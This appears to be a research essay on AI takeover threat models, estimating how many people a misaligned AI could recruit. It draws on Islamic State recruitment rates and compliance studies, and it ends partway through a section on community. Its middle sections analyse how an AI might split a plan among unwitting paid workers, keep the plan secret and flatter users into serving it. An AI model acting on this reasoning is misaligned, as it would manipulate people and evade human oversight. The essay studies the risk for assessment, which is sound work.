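# Using extremist recruitment rates to estimate how many people an AI could recruit

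## What extremist recruitment rates measure and when they carry over

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system would have no body, so it might need people to act for it in the physical world, for example to sign a lease or move equipment. Anyone estimating the risk from such systems has to ask how many people one could recruit.

Extremist movements have the best-known record of recruiting strangers over the internet. *Research Perspectives on Online Radicalisation* (Meleagrou-Hitchens and Kaderbhai, 2017) traces their interest in the medium back to American neo-Nazis in 1983. The largest case is Islamic State, the jihadist group that held territory in Syria and Iraq from 2014 until March 2019. Its propaganda probably reached more than a hundred million adults in Western countries, and about five thousand Western adults went to join it.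 Dividing the second number by the first gives a recruitment rate, which could be multiplied by the number of people an AI could reach to estimate how many it could recruit. Whether that estimate is meaningful depends on what the rate measures.

### Why an AI might need people

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considers what would happen if AI systems of roughly human ability worked together to overthrow humanity. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Their weak point would be the servers, which people could find and switch off. The AIs would therefore want machines and buildings that officially belonged to humans, and for that they would need human allies. Karnofsky expects them to win allies through manipulation,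 deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later.

Karnofsky also thinks a fairly modest amount of safe property would be enough. This matters a good deal for recruitment, because only a few people would need to own it.

Other writers give people a similar role. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, said in a November 2026 lecture that an AI working against a company or a government could "recruit human allies" or play off people with conflicting goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts human extinction, think a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first, according to The Spectator. A forum post, *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, goes further. It argues that if an AI can shape opinion on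 a large scale but cannot yet seize infrastructure without a serious risk of detection and shutdown, its best strategy is to build broad human support first. The people who make this argument agree that an AI would have a use for helpers, but they differ by orders of magnitude on how many, from a handful of property holders to a sizeable part of the public.

An AI's need for human recruits might also disappear. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that political and military leaders could replace their human personnel with loyal AI systems and so no longer have to win human supporters. The same reasoning applies to an AI acting for itself, which would have to persuade fewer people as machines became able to do more of the work. For now, AI agents hire people for physical errands. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reported that RentAHuman, a marketplace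 that opened for this purpose in February 2026, soon had nearly 600,000 registered workers.

### A rate for Islamic State

A recruitment rate is the number of people recruited divided by the number exposed to the recruiter's message, over a stated period. People count as exposed if they saw or received a message at least once, whether or not they responded. Both numbers are somewhat difficult to estimate for Islamic State.

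*From Daesh to 'Diaspora'* (Cook and Vale, 2018) gives the fullest count of people recruited. It uses 283 government, academic and press sources to count the foreigners who became affiliated with Islamic State in Syria and Iraq between April 2013 and June 2018, and finds up to 41,490 from 80 countries. These include 5,904 people from Western Europe, 272 from the United States, 214 from Australia, up to 100 from Canada and up to 11 from New Zealand, for a total of 6,501 Westerners. Up to 1,598 of the Westerners were minors, including some infants born in Islamic State territory. It is better to leave out the minors because infants can't be persuaded to join, although this also excludes some teenagers who chose to go. About 4,900 adults remain.

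*ISIS in the West* (Bergen, Schuster and Sterman, 2015) gives a close estimate of 4,500 Westerners, although it stops in November 2015 and includes other militant groups. However, Cook and Vale's count includes people who were coerced into travelling, and they could not always tell whether a government's total of "foreign fighters" included women and children. Where it did not, subtracting the minors makes the count too low. The true number could be a third higher, but that error is small compared with the ones discussed next.

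The number of people exposed is much harder to estimate. Meleagrou-Hitchens and Kaderbhai, citing the media scholar Cristina Archetti, note that a video on a website has not reached anyone until somebody watches it. The most useful evidence comes from the United States, where Sarah Redmond and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, surveyed a representative sample of adults about the beheading videos that Islamic State posted in 2014. About one in five had watched at least part of one, OC Weekly reported, and about 5 percent had watched one to the end, according to UC Irvine. A HuffPost poll in late 2014 found that 9 percent of Americans had watched a beheading and 23 percent had watched other parts of the videos. Exposure may have been much higher among young people, which matters because the Western recruits in Bergen and colleagues' data were 24 years old on average. In an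 online survey of young adults, 57 percent had watched an Islamic State video outside the news, according to the University of Kent's *ISIS online propaganda makes people feel nauseous but also provokes curiosity*.

Take one in five, and suppose that it also holds for Western Europe, Canada and Australasia, which is a guess. These countries and the United States had roughly 630 million adult residents in the mid-2010s. The sum is then:

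4,900 ÷ (0.20 × 630 million) = 4,900 ÷ 126 million ≈ 39 per million

That is about one recruit for every 26,000 people exposed over roughly five years. This is a reasonable headline figure, but it changes greatly with a different choice of denominator.

| Denominator | People | Recruits per million | One recruit in |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adult residents | 630 million | 8 | 130,000 |
| Adults who saw at least part of a beheading video (20%) | 126 million | 39 | 26,000 |
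| Adults who watched a whole one (5%) | 31 million | 160 | 6,400 |
| Adult Muslims (rough figure) | 20 million | 250 | 4,100 |
| Adults who exchanged messages with a recruiter (invented figure) | 50,000 | 98,000 | 10 |

The recruiter and the recruits are the same in every row, yet the rate rises by a factor of more than 12,000 from top to bottom. No one has counted the conversations in the last row, so the 50,000 only shows the scale. For comparison, J.M. Berger and Jonathon Morgan estimated that between 46,000 and 90,000 Twitter accounts worldwide supported Islamic State in autumn 2014, a figure that Bergen and colleagues cite.

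The numerator can move too. Of the 474 Western fighters whom Bergen and colleagues could identify, news reports linked almost a third to online jihadist circles or to radicalisation online. If only that third counts as recruited over the internet, 39 per million becomes 13. (This may be too strict, since reporters do not see private messages. Among Americans the share active online was almost nine in ten.)

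A statement such as "extremists recruit one person in 26,000" is incomplete without the population used as the denominator. A low rate quoted to reassure people and a high rate quoted to alarm them may both describe the same 4,900 travellers.

### Self-selection

The people who watched Islamic State's videos were self-selected rather than a random sample of the public. According to the Global Coalition's *Why do we watch Daesh beheadings?*, the Irvine researchers chose the beheading videos for their study because television networks did not broadcast them and people had to search for them. When people already inclined to join seek out a message, exposure and joining are correlated even if the message persuades nobody. This self-selection makes the recruitment rate among viewers higher than the rate the same video would achieve among people who had not looked for it.

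Many viewers had other motives. The UC Irvine account emphasizes fear, and the University of Kent researchers found disgust and morbid curiosity. Such viewers add to the denominator of the recruitment rate but add almost nothing to the numerator.

Experiments give some idea of how much of the link between watching extremist material and radicalisation is persuasion. *Terrorism and the internet*, by Binder and Kenyon, summarises a meta-analysis by Wolfowicz and colleagues, which pooled earlier studies. In four experiments, where the researchers decided who saw the material, mere exposure raised measures of radicalisation by 0.08 of a standard deviation, which is a very small effect. In observational studies, where people chose what to look at, the correlation between online exposure to radical content and radicalisation was 0.22 for active use and 0.24 for passive use. On the usual conversion,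 a correlation of 0.24 corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation, six times the experimental effect. Part of that difference could be real influence that a short experiment cannot reproduce, and scoring higher on a radicalisation scale is very different from moving to Syria. Even so, self-selection probably explains a good deal of the difference.

People inclined to join Islamic State were more likely to watch its videos, so the headline rate may overstate how many people a video would recruit from the whole population. It can do so by a factor of five at most, because viewers were a fifth of all adults. Even if everyone inclined to join had watched, such people would have been only five times as common among viewers as in the population. Suppose Islamic State had shown a video to every Western adult. If the extra showings put nobody off, it would still have recruited at least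 the 4,900 people it did, or 8 per million. If the people who never watched were as persuadable as those who did, it would have recruited 39 per million. The rate would lie between these two figures, which are the first two rows of the table. An error of up to a factor of five is tolerable in this kind of estimate.

The highest possible recruitment rate rises as the group used as the denominator gets smaller. If 50,000 people were in conversation with a recruiter (an invented figure), they would be one adult in 12,600, and nearly all of them might have started the conversation because they were already thinking of going. "One in ten" therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that a recruiter wins over a stranger picked at random, which is what one would want to know about an AI that can open millions of conversations.

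The videos may also not have been what recruited these people. Bergen and colleagues describe Jejoen Bontinck, a Belgian teenager who came to the radical group Sharia4Belgium through a neighbour, sat through a 24-week training programme at its headquarters, and reportedly left for Syria after a phone call from a neighbour who had already gone. Over a third of the Westerners in their data had a family connection to jihad. Most governments that reported to the United Nations on the subject in 2015 still regarded direct personal contact as a core part of recruitment. Meleagrou-Hitchens and Kaderbhai find a consensus among researchers that the internet speeds up and eases radicalisation but does not cause it alone. Dividing all 4,900 recruits by the videos' audience therefore attributes to the videos recruitment that also depended on relatives, neighbours and friends. An AI with only the equivalent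 of the videos should be expected to recruit a smaller share of its audience than that calculation gives.

### The reference class problem

A reference class is a set of past cases whose rate someone uses to predict a new case. Any new case belongs to many such sets, with different rates, and arithmetic can't determine which set is right. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem.

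Even within the Islamic State data, one country's recruitment rate does not always carry over to another. France and Italy have about the same number of adults, but by the upper figures for minors in Cook and Vale, some 1,200 adults went from France and some 120 from Italy. France has perhaps twice as many Muslims, but adjusting for that still leaves a fivefold difference in rates. Someone who used the French rate in 2013 to predict the Italian number would have overestimated it by a factor of ten, even though the countries are neighbours and the recruiter and propaganda were the same.

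The gap between Western Europe and the United States is wider. If one in five adults in each region saw the videos, Western Europe produced about 67 recruits per million people exposed and the United States about 5. Bergen and colleagues point to Europe's more developed jihadist networks. Policing also matters, so an American recruitment rate partly measures how well the FBI stopped people from going. Of the 83 Americans in their wider sample, which includes people who only plotted to travel or helped others do so, the authorities arrested 60 before they reached Syria. The official American figure at the time, 250, combined people who had tried to go with people who had arrived, and the researchers could name only 23 who had arrived.

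Recruitment rates can also become outdated quickly. The flow of foreigners to Islamic State fell from a peak of 2,000 a month in 2014 to 50 a month by 2016, according to figures that Cook and Vale cite. The group was losing the territory it had invited people to live in, and borders had become harder to cross. A forecast for 2016 that used the 2014 peak would have been forty times too high. Recruitment to jihadist groups did not stop, however. An analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague documents Europeans and North Americans who travelled or tried to travel to such groups in sub-Saharan Africa between January 2019 and August 2026, and treats them as a latent threat.

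Rates for one organisation differ this much even between neighbouring countries and between nearby years. Applying Islamic State's rates to an AI system is a much larger extrapolation, because it changes the recruiter, the audience, the cause and usually what the recruiter asks people to do.

### When a rate transfers

Transfer means using a rate measured for one recruiter and audience to predict the result for another. It is possible to say exactly when this works. Sort people into types, so that everyone of a given type responds to a given recruiter at the same rate. The new recruitment rate is then a sum over the types: the share of each type in the new audience, times the rate at which the new recruiter converts that type. In symbols,

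R = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ

where R is the new rate, sᵢ is the share of type i in the new audience and cᵢ is the rate at which the new recruiter converts people of type i. The old rate carries over if the shares and the conversion rates are the same as before. It can also carry over by luck, if one goes up as the other goes down, but nobody should plan on that.

The number of recruits can depend heavily on the share of the audience already predisposed to join. In a hypothetical case, a recruiter's message reaches a million people, of whom 0.1 percent, or 1,000, are predisposed. If 5 percent of them join, that gives 50 recruits. If the other 999,000 join at a rate of one in a million, they add about one more, for a total of 51.

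If the same recruiter addresses an audience in which only 0.01 percent, or 100 people, are predisposed, those 100 yield 5 recruits and the rest again yield about one, for a total of 6. The recruitment rate has fallen by a factor of more than eight, although the recruiter is just as skilled and the message is the same.

The two audiences could even come from the same country. If 0.01 percent of the population is predisposed, and predisposed people are ten times as likely as others to go looking for the message, then about 0.1 percent of those who find it will be predisposed. Because of this self-selection, the recruiter would get 51 recruits per million people who come looking and 6 per million people contacted at random.

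A different recruiter can instead raise the total. Suppose a recruiter facing the first audience has little to offer the predisposed and converts 0.5 percent of them, a tenth of the old rate, but also converts one in 10,000 ordinary people. The predisposed now yield 5 recruits and everyone else yields about 100. The total doubles to about 105, although the recruiter does far worse with the only people who mattered before. Ordinary people are nearly the whole audience, so a small improvement with them outweighs a large loss among the predisposed.

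The historical record supplies only the total. A rate of 51 per million is equally consistent with a tiny predisposed minority in an otherwise immune population and with a population in which everyone has the same 51-in-a-million chance. If there is a small minority, the rate depends almost entirely on who is in the audience, but if everyone is alike, changing the audience makes no difference. Islamic State recruits clustered strongly in families and particular countries, which suggests a predisposed minority, but the figures don't show how large it was or how readily it converted.

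### Too high, too low, or the wrong comparison

People who accept extremist recruitment rates as a starting point can still disagree about whether to adjust them up or down for an AI. One view is that the rates are too high. Islamic State recruited from people who already shared its religion, or thought they did, and it could offer them a community and a country to live in. A misaligned AI has no such group of existing believers. On this view, almost no one is predisposed to join it, so its recruitment rate would be close to the one-in-a-million rate among people who aren't predisposed. The size of the correction depends on how much belonging and shared belief explain why people join extremist groups.

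The rate could instead be too low. The 4,900 people left home for a war, and a recruiter who asked for less would presumably get more recruits. An AI might also have money, convincing false identities, and the capacity to talk to each person separately for as long as that person likes, all of which Islamic State lacked or used sparingly. These would work on ordinary people, as in the last version of the invented case. The reasoning is sound, but the argument needs evidence that the conversion rate for ordinary people would rise substantially, because a one-in-a-million rate that doubles is still negligible.

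Another objection is that extremist movements are the wrong reference class, so adjusting their recruitment rates up or down won't help. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares an AI agent to the planner in a heist film, who assembles a team of specialists and gives each of them instructions on a need-to-know basis. The AI would hire its team, and taking a job is different from joining a movement. Someone who accepts an errand through RentAHuman need not share the client's cause, or know that there is one. The natural rate to use is the share of job offers that people accept, and counts of extremist recruits, such as the number of Belgians who went to Raqqa, are a poor basis for estimating it.

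This objection is persuasive for hired help and for people who do not know whom they are helping. It is much weaker for people who would have to know what the AI was and risk prison to help it anyway. Extremist movements are still about the closest comparison for them.

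## Deciding which kind of helper is being counted

The figure of 39 recruits per million for Islamic State counts people who moved to a war zone, and most other extremist figures count people who fought, attacked someone or tried to. An AI might only need somebody to collect a parcel, sign a form or open an account. People agree to these kinds of help at very different rates, so an assessor has to decide what help a plan requires before picking a rate to correct.

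This choice has to come first because each correction affects some helpers much more than others. A higher fee could double the number of people willing to run an errand without adding anyone willing to go to prison for the AI. The lack of a shared religion might rule out nearly everyone who would have joined a group like Islamic State, but it makes no difference to a courier who never learns who the client is.

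### Four kinds of helper

An unwitting helper does a task without knowing its purpose or who is behind it. A paid helper does a limited task for money, whether or not they suspect its purpose. A sympathetic helper gives limited help because they like the recruiter or agree with it. A committed recruit adopts the recruiter's cause and accepts serious, lasting personal risk for it.

| Kind of helper | What they must know | Risk they accept | How long they must stay | Nearest extremist figure |
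|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting helper | Only the task | None that they know of | Minutes to days | None |
| Paid helper | The task and the fee | Usually small, larger if they suspect a crime | One job, perhaps repeated | None (the share of job offers that people accept is closer) |
| Sympathetic helper | Who the recruiter is, or claims to be | Usually small, though giving money to a banned group is a serious crime | One act, or now and then for months | Members of online groups, donors, people who share material |
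| Committed recruit | The cause, and much of what they are helping to do | Prison, injury or death | Months or years | Travellers, fighters, attackers |

Counts of extremist recruits leave out unwitting helpers, although extremist movements use them all the time. For example, many of Islamic State's Western recruits flew to Turkey on ordinary tickets, and any travel agents who unknowingly helped by selling those tickets are not counted.

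A helper can be both paid and unwitting, like a courier who carries a parcel for a fee without knowing what is in it. An estimate should count anyone who fits two descriptions only once, under whichever heading supplied the acceptance rate. People can also change kind. A courier who opens the parcel, understands what it is for and carries on now accepts a much larger risk and is more likely to back out. The loss rate is the share of people who agree to help but drop out, are reported or are caught before they finish. It should be much lower for a ten-minute errand than for a year of hiding something from the police.

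### Opinion and action

*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes two pyramids, one for opinions and one for actions. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people who do not care about the cause. Above them are sympathisers, who believe in the cause but do not justify violence, then people who do justify it, and at the top people who feel a personal moral duty to use violence. At the base of the action pyramid are people who do nothing for the cause. Above them are activists, who work for it legally, then radicals, who break the law for it, and at the top terrorists, who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone high in one is not necessarily high in the other.

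Many more people can hold a radical opinion than act on it, as surveys of Muslims in the United States show. In different polls, between a third and just over half agreed that the war on terrorism is a war on Islam, which McCauley and Moskalenko treat as sympathy with the jihadist cause. At least 5 percent thought that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified, and about 3 percent agreed that jihad was a personal moral obligation. In *QAnon* (2021), Moskalenko and McCauley estimate this last group at 75,000 people, although 3 percent of the 2.15 million adults they start from is nearer 65,000. They compare it with fewer than 100 American Muslims whom a researcher had linked to terrorism between 2016 and 2018. Even if all of these people belonged to the 3 percent, they would make up only about one in 650 of those 65,000.

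The survey figure is uncertain because one of the polls behind it had 211 respondents, so 3 percent is about six people, and because some who call jihad an obligation may not mean violence. But even a fifth of the 65,000 would be more than a hundred people with the opinion for each one who acted on it.

The gap is far wider for QAnon, an American conspiracy theory about a Satan-worshipping elite. In a December 2020 poll, 17 percent of adults agreed with its central claim, which Moskalenko and McCauley project to 36 million people. By 24 February 2021, researchers had counted 56 QAnon followers who had committed an ideologically motivated crime, including those who broke into the Capitol on 6 January, or 1.6 per million believers. The count is low, since prosecutors were still charging rioters, and the estimate of believers is probably high, since agreeing with a sentence in a poll takes no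 commitment. Even if both are wrong by a factor of ten, the rate is only about 160 per million.

The rate is much higher once it includes small acts. Moskalenko and McCauley cite a 2020 NBC News report that QAnon groups on Facebook had millions of members. If the total was three million, then 83,000 per million believers had joined a group, more than 50,000 times the rate for crime. Membership overstates help, because some people join out of curiosity and others belong to several groups. But even if only one member in a hundred ever did something useful, such as passing on a post or donating money, that would be 30,000 people, over 500 times the number of offenders.

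There seems to be no standard factor for converting a count of fighters into a count of people who would do something smaller. For Islamic State, Berger and Morgan's upper estimate of 90,000 supportive Twitter accounts is only about twice the 41,490 foreigners who joined the group in Syria and Iraq. The comparison is rough, because the Twitter figure covers one platform in one autumn and the other figure covers five years. Still, a ratio of about two for one movement and hundreds or thousands for another is too wide a range to provide a rule of thumb.

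The number of people who hold radical ideas doesn't limit the number who act, either. McCauley and Moskalenko observe that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them, but that many people without such ideas join in radical action. They follow a friend or a relative, or they want status, excitement or a way out of their own problems. Winning people's agreement would bring an AI few helpers, but the AI could also get help from people who don't agree with it.

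Many people with radical opinions may also lack the opportunity to act. McCauley and Moskalenko give the example of Humam al-Balawi, who posted jihadist material online for months and did nothing else until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then carried out a suicide attack on a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan. If lack of opportunity holds back many sympathisers, a recruiter that gave each of them a specific, manageable task would get more help than the surveys suggest, though one case isn't enough to estimate how much more.

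### Whether small tasks lead to larger ones

If small tasks reliably led to larger ones, the distinction between kinds of helper would matter less, because an AI could begin with errands and end up with committed recruits. There is some evidence for this among terrorists. John Horgan, whose work McCauley and Moskalenko review, found that terrorists usually moved gradually from legal activism to small supporting jobs and then to violence. But this finding comes from looking back at people who did become violent. To make a forecast, we would also need to know how many people did a small job and then stopped. Horgan also noted that very few of the people who marched in Northern Ireland became directly involved with the Provisional IRA.

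Experimenters can start with the small job instead. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the original experiments, run in California, in 1966 as *Compliance Without Pressure*. In one, a caller asked housewives a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later the caller phoned again and asked whether five or six men could come to the house for two hours and go through the cupboards to list every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of women who heard only the large request. In the other experiment, researchers asked residents to put up a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front yards. Only 17 percent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had earlier agreed to display a tiny sign on the same subject. Both experiments measured whether people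 agreed, which is easier than following through.

Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and later studies have found it to be smaller. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled 37 results from studies of requests for help, such as volunteering or giving to charity. The average effect was 0.44 of a standard deviation. On the usual conversion, that slightly more than doubles the odds of a yes, so if 20 percent of people would normally agree to a request, the effect raises that to about 36 percent. Ferguson and colleagues could not rule out that the average was too high because studies that failed to find the effect went unpublished.

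The effect is also unreliable. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* repeated the original experiment and found the effect in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013. The effect can also reverse. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) varied who made the second request and when. The small request increased agreement in every case except when the same person asked again immediately, which made people less likely to agree than if they had never heard the small request. The usual explanation for the effect is that people who have helped once come to see themselves as helpful, so a more demanding first task should make them more likely to agree to the second request. An early meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), did not find that pattern.

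An AI would mostly be asking strangers remotely, and the evidence on remote requests is more favourable to it. Freedman and Fraser got their first result by telephone. For *Fund-Raising on the Web*, Gueguen and Jacob (2001) e-mailed 1,008 people picked at random from mailing lists and invited them to a humanitarian organisation's website. Visitors were more likely to comply with a request for a donation if the site had first asked them to sign a petition. The effect therefore still occurs remotely, at least for a good cause and a small sum.

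These findings all concern requests to do good. For bad acts, Ferguson and colleagues pooled another 132 results from studies with 14,443 participants in total. In these studies, researchers had some participants do, remember or imagine something wrong, and compared them with a control group. These participants were not reliably more likely than the controls to do something else wrong. When they next had a chance to do good, they did more good than the controls, as if to make up for the first act. This is the nearest thing to an experimental test of a slippery slope into wrongdoing, and it doesn't support the idea. It isn't decisive, because the misdeeds were minor or imaginary, whereas someone who has committed a real crime for a recruiter may carry on for fear of exposure.

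Even if the effect did extend to serious crimes, one step would not be enough to turn errand runners into committed recruits. If one person in 26,000 would accept a request, slightly more than doubling the odds would raise that to about one in 12,000. A long series of steps could matter much more if each doubled the odds again, but these experiments tested only one. There is also some reason to doubt that legal favours lead naturally to illegal ones. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) reports that activism and radicalism are separate dimensions in surveys of what people would be willing to do for a cause.

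### Orders from an authority

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s took people through a long series of steps. An experimenter told each volunteer that the study was about memory and asked them to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and adding 15 each time. The other person was an actor and received no shocks. In one version, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the highest level, 450 volts, according to the British Psychological Society. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6 percent obeyed to the end.

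Recent volunteers have been at least as obedient, although the modern versions are milder. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 people in Poland pressed all ten switches in the standard role, going up to 150 volts. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers had disobeyed in tests with real shocks. The identity of the authority seems to matter little. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes a replication in which people obeyed women as much as men. Science in Poland reports that when Konrad Maj and colleagues replaced the professor with a robot, 90 percent of participants still pressed every switch.

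These percentages are much too high for strangers whom an AI contacts online. Everyone in the experiments had already agreed to take part and, in most cases, had travelled to a laboratory. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram reported that about 12 percent of the New Haven residents he invited by letter responded. If 65 percent of them would have obeyed fully, that is about 8 percent of the people he wrote to. (Other volunteers answered a newspaper advertisement, so this is only a rough figure.)

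Haslam and colleagues found that the distance between the volunteer and the experimenter was one of eight features of the set-up that affected obedience. When Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, only 9 of 40 people obeyed to the end. Some of the others told him they were raising the voltage when they weren't. The telephone version is the best guide to remote requests, and it lowers the share of invited people who obeyed to the end to about 3 percent. The volunteers were also responding to a university, with a scientist supervising and apparently taking responsibility. An AI without similar backing would probably recruit a smaller share.

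In another, more worrying version of Milgram's experiment, volunteers only read out the questions while somebody else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. People seem much more willing to contribute to harm when somebody else performs the harmful act.

### Many limited helpers in place of a few committed ones

An AI might not need committed recruits if it could divide a plan into pieces that each look harmless and give each piece to a different person, because nobody would have to agree to the whole plan. The legal scholar Joshua Krook makes this argument in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. In one of his scenarios, a user tells an AI agent to make lots of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people online to establish the company, arrange its finances and organise its meetings, and they need not know what the company is for. *A Website Puts Human Labor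 Up for Rent*, a legal commentary published by JURIST in July 2026, describes a hypothetical agent that learns a person's daily routine by having several workers each report one ordinary fact. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but neither requires the workers to do anything unusual.

Criminal law calls someone in this position an innocent agent, meaning a person who does not know that somebody else is using them to commit a crime. The law treats the person who set the act in motion as the perpetrator. In the sixteenth-century English case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, and the wife escaped conviction because she did not know about the poison.

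Under the innocent agent principle, a truly unwitting helper faces little legal risk, so fear of punishment should deter few of them. But a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may be guilty through wilful ignorance, as Krook points out. The share of people who accept a job should therefore fall as its purpose becomes easier to guess.

The principle works less well when an AI gives the orders, because it passes the blame up to whoever planned the crime, and there may be no such person. Krook works through five scenarios, each involving a user, an AI agent, its developer and a hired worker. Of the twenty positions, only one carries clear liability, ten carry liability that depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and nine carry none. If the police can't identify the user, the worker may be the only human they can find, which gives them a strong reason to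 pursue the worker. Krook also proposes making workers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent, where a risk is common knowledge. Workers would then have more reason to turn down strange jobs, so acceptance rates from before the change would overstate how many would accept.

The main objection to the argument is that some tasks can't be divided up. Skill is one obstacle. McCauley and Moskalenko think that terrorists who trained in al-Qaeda camps are probably capable of deadlier attacks than people without that training. An AI could hire skilled people, but they are also better at working out what a job is for. Access is a harder problem. If only six engineers can enter a server room, the AI needs one of them, however many couriers it has.

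Loyalty becomes important when somebody starts to investigate. Karnofsky's scenario requires humans to own the property where AI systems run. A paid helper might readily sign a lease, but would have little reason to lie to the police about it a year later. Keeping the building safe after the police get in touch may therefore require a committed recruit.

Secrecy also gets harder as the number of helpers grows. Suppose a plan has 20 tasks, all of them necessary, and each helper has a 10 percent chance of dropping out. With one helper per task, the chance of completing all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. With three per task it rises to 98 percent, since a task fails only if all three drop out. But suppose each helper also has a 1 percent chance of telling the authorities something that exposes the plan. The chance that at least one does so is 18 percent with 20 helpers and 45 percent with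 60. One committed recruit who did all 20 tasks would pose a 1 percent risk. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that helpers act independently. It also overstates the danger from helpers who know too little to expose anything, and an AI that could wait and replace only those who dropped out would need about 22 people, not 60. A crowd is therefore a poor replacement for a committed recruit when the plan is urgent or when helpers can work out what it is from their tasks.

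The substitution argument is convincing for ordinary jobs, which probably make up a large part of what an AI would want done. It fails for insiders and for anyone who has to hold out under questioning. A plan may well need both kinds of help, say 200 errands and one engineer. An estimate should then give a separate number for each, because extra errand runners can't replace a missing engineer.

### Errors to watch for

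Using the recruitment rate for fighters to estimate how many people would do a short job gives a number that is far too low. Suppose an AI reaches ten million people and needs 2,000 of them to do short jobs. At 39 recruits per million, it would get 390, and the plan looks impossible. If one person in a hundred accepted, it would get 100,000. That rate is invented, but it isn't outlandish for paid work.

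If the plan needs people who will knowingly risk prison, the estimate should still start from about 390. Starting from the 100,000 would be the opposite error, and it is an easy one to make after reading about Milgram or about RentAHuman's hundreds of thousands of registered workers. The number may be lower than 390 because an AI has no religion or homeland to offer.

Rates for different helpers also measure different things. The figure of 39 per million counts each person once, over about five years. An acceptance rate for jobs applies to a single offer, and one worker can accept many. If an AI's helpers complete 10,000 errands, that could be the work of 200 people doing 50 each, and catching a few of them would do far more damage to the operation than if each errand had a different helper.

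An assessor can also easily mistake people who like an AI for people who would help it. Moskalenko and McCauley think that policing radical opinion instead of radical action exaggerates the threat a hundredfold. An assessor who used a survey count of an AI's sympathizers as its number of recruits could make an error at least as large.

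## Correcting for appeals to identity, community and the afterlife

Islamic State could tell a young Muslim in Brussels that joining was a religious duty, that fellow believers were waiting in Syria, and that God would reward anyone who died there. An AI would lack these appeals, but how much this should lower its rate below 39 recruits per million depends on how many recruits each appeal produced and whether an AI could supply a substitute. Some people have already become strongly attached to chatbots, which provides a little evidence about substitutes.

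### Identity

According to the psychologist Arie Kruglanski's significance quest theory, everyone wants to matter, and people become open to extremism when they have lost standing or see a chance to gain a great deal of it. They can lose standing when they lose a job or when a group they belong to is humiliated. To become extremists, they also need a narrative in which fighting restores their significance, and a network of people who believe it.

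Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski tested the theory in 2017 on a database of nearly 1,500 American extremists. Those who had failed at work or in their relationships were more likely than the others to have used violence, and so were those with radicalised friends. But the database includes only extremists. It leaves out the millions of people who lose a job every year and don't join an extremist group, so we can't use it to estimate how much a humiliation raises the chance of becoming an extremist.

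William Swann, another psychologist, studies identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that people experience a threat to the group as a threat to themselves. During the Libyan revolution of 2011, Swann, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 179 members of rebel battalions. When asked which group they felt most fused with, 45 percent of the frontline fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28 percent of those in supporting jobs. The anthropologist Scott Atran and colleagues interviewed men who were fighting Islamic State in Iraq, and some captured Islamic State fighters. The men most willing to make sacrifices had values they refused to trade for money or comfort and put above even their families.

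This research better explains why people keep fighting than why they join. Men who have been under fire together may feel fused because of it. Fusion therefore matters mainly for the loss rate, because a recruit who feels no bond with a group should be quicker to quit or talk to the police.

An AI could easily offer significance by telling a user that they have made a great discovery or that it has chosen them for a mission. Chatbots have told users such things without anyone planning it. Fusion would be harder because it usually grows out of shared hardship or a sense of kinship. It may still be possible, since Jonas Kunst and colleagues found in 2019 that people can fuse with a political leader as well as with a group. But an AI clearly lacks a population that already identifies with it, whereas most of Islamic State's Western recruits had thought of themselves as Muslims all their lives.

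Converts to Islam give a rough idea of how well Islamic State did without that advantage. In 2016 the ICCT reported that converts made up between 6 and 23 percent of foreign fighters, depending on the European country. Applied to the 4,900 Western adults, those percentages give between about 290 and 1,130 converts. If a fifth of the West's 610 million non-Muslim adults saw the videos, the recruitment rate among them was:

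290 ÷ 122 million ≈ 2.4 per million, up to 1,130 ÷ 122 million ≈ 9.2 per million

This is between a quarter and a sixteenth of the headline rate. Even these figures may be too high for a recruiter who starts from nothing, because some of the converts had become Muslims through a marriage or a friend years before Islamic State existed. They already had the identity its propaganda appealed to when it reached them.

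### Community

*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) is the best-known account of conversion through personal ties. It is based on observation of a small group on the American West Coast from early 1962 to mid-1963. The group expected God to return the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark disguised its name, but it was an early American branch of the Unification Church, whose members later became known as Moonies. By mid-1963 it had 21 converts.

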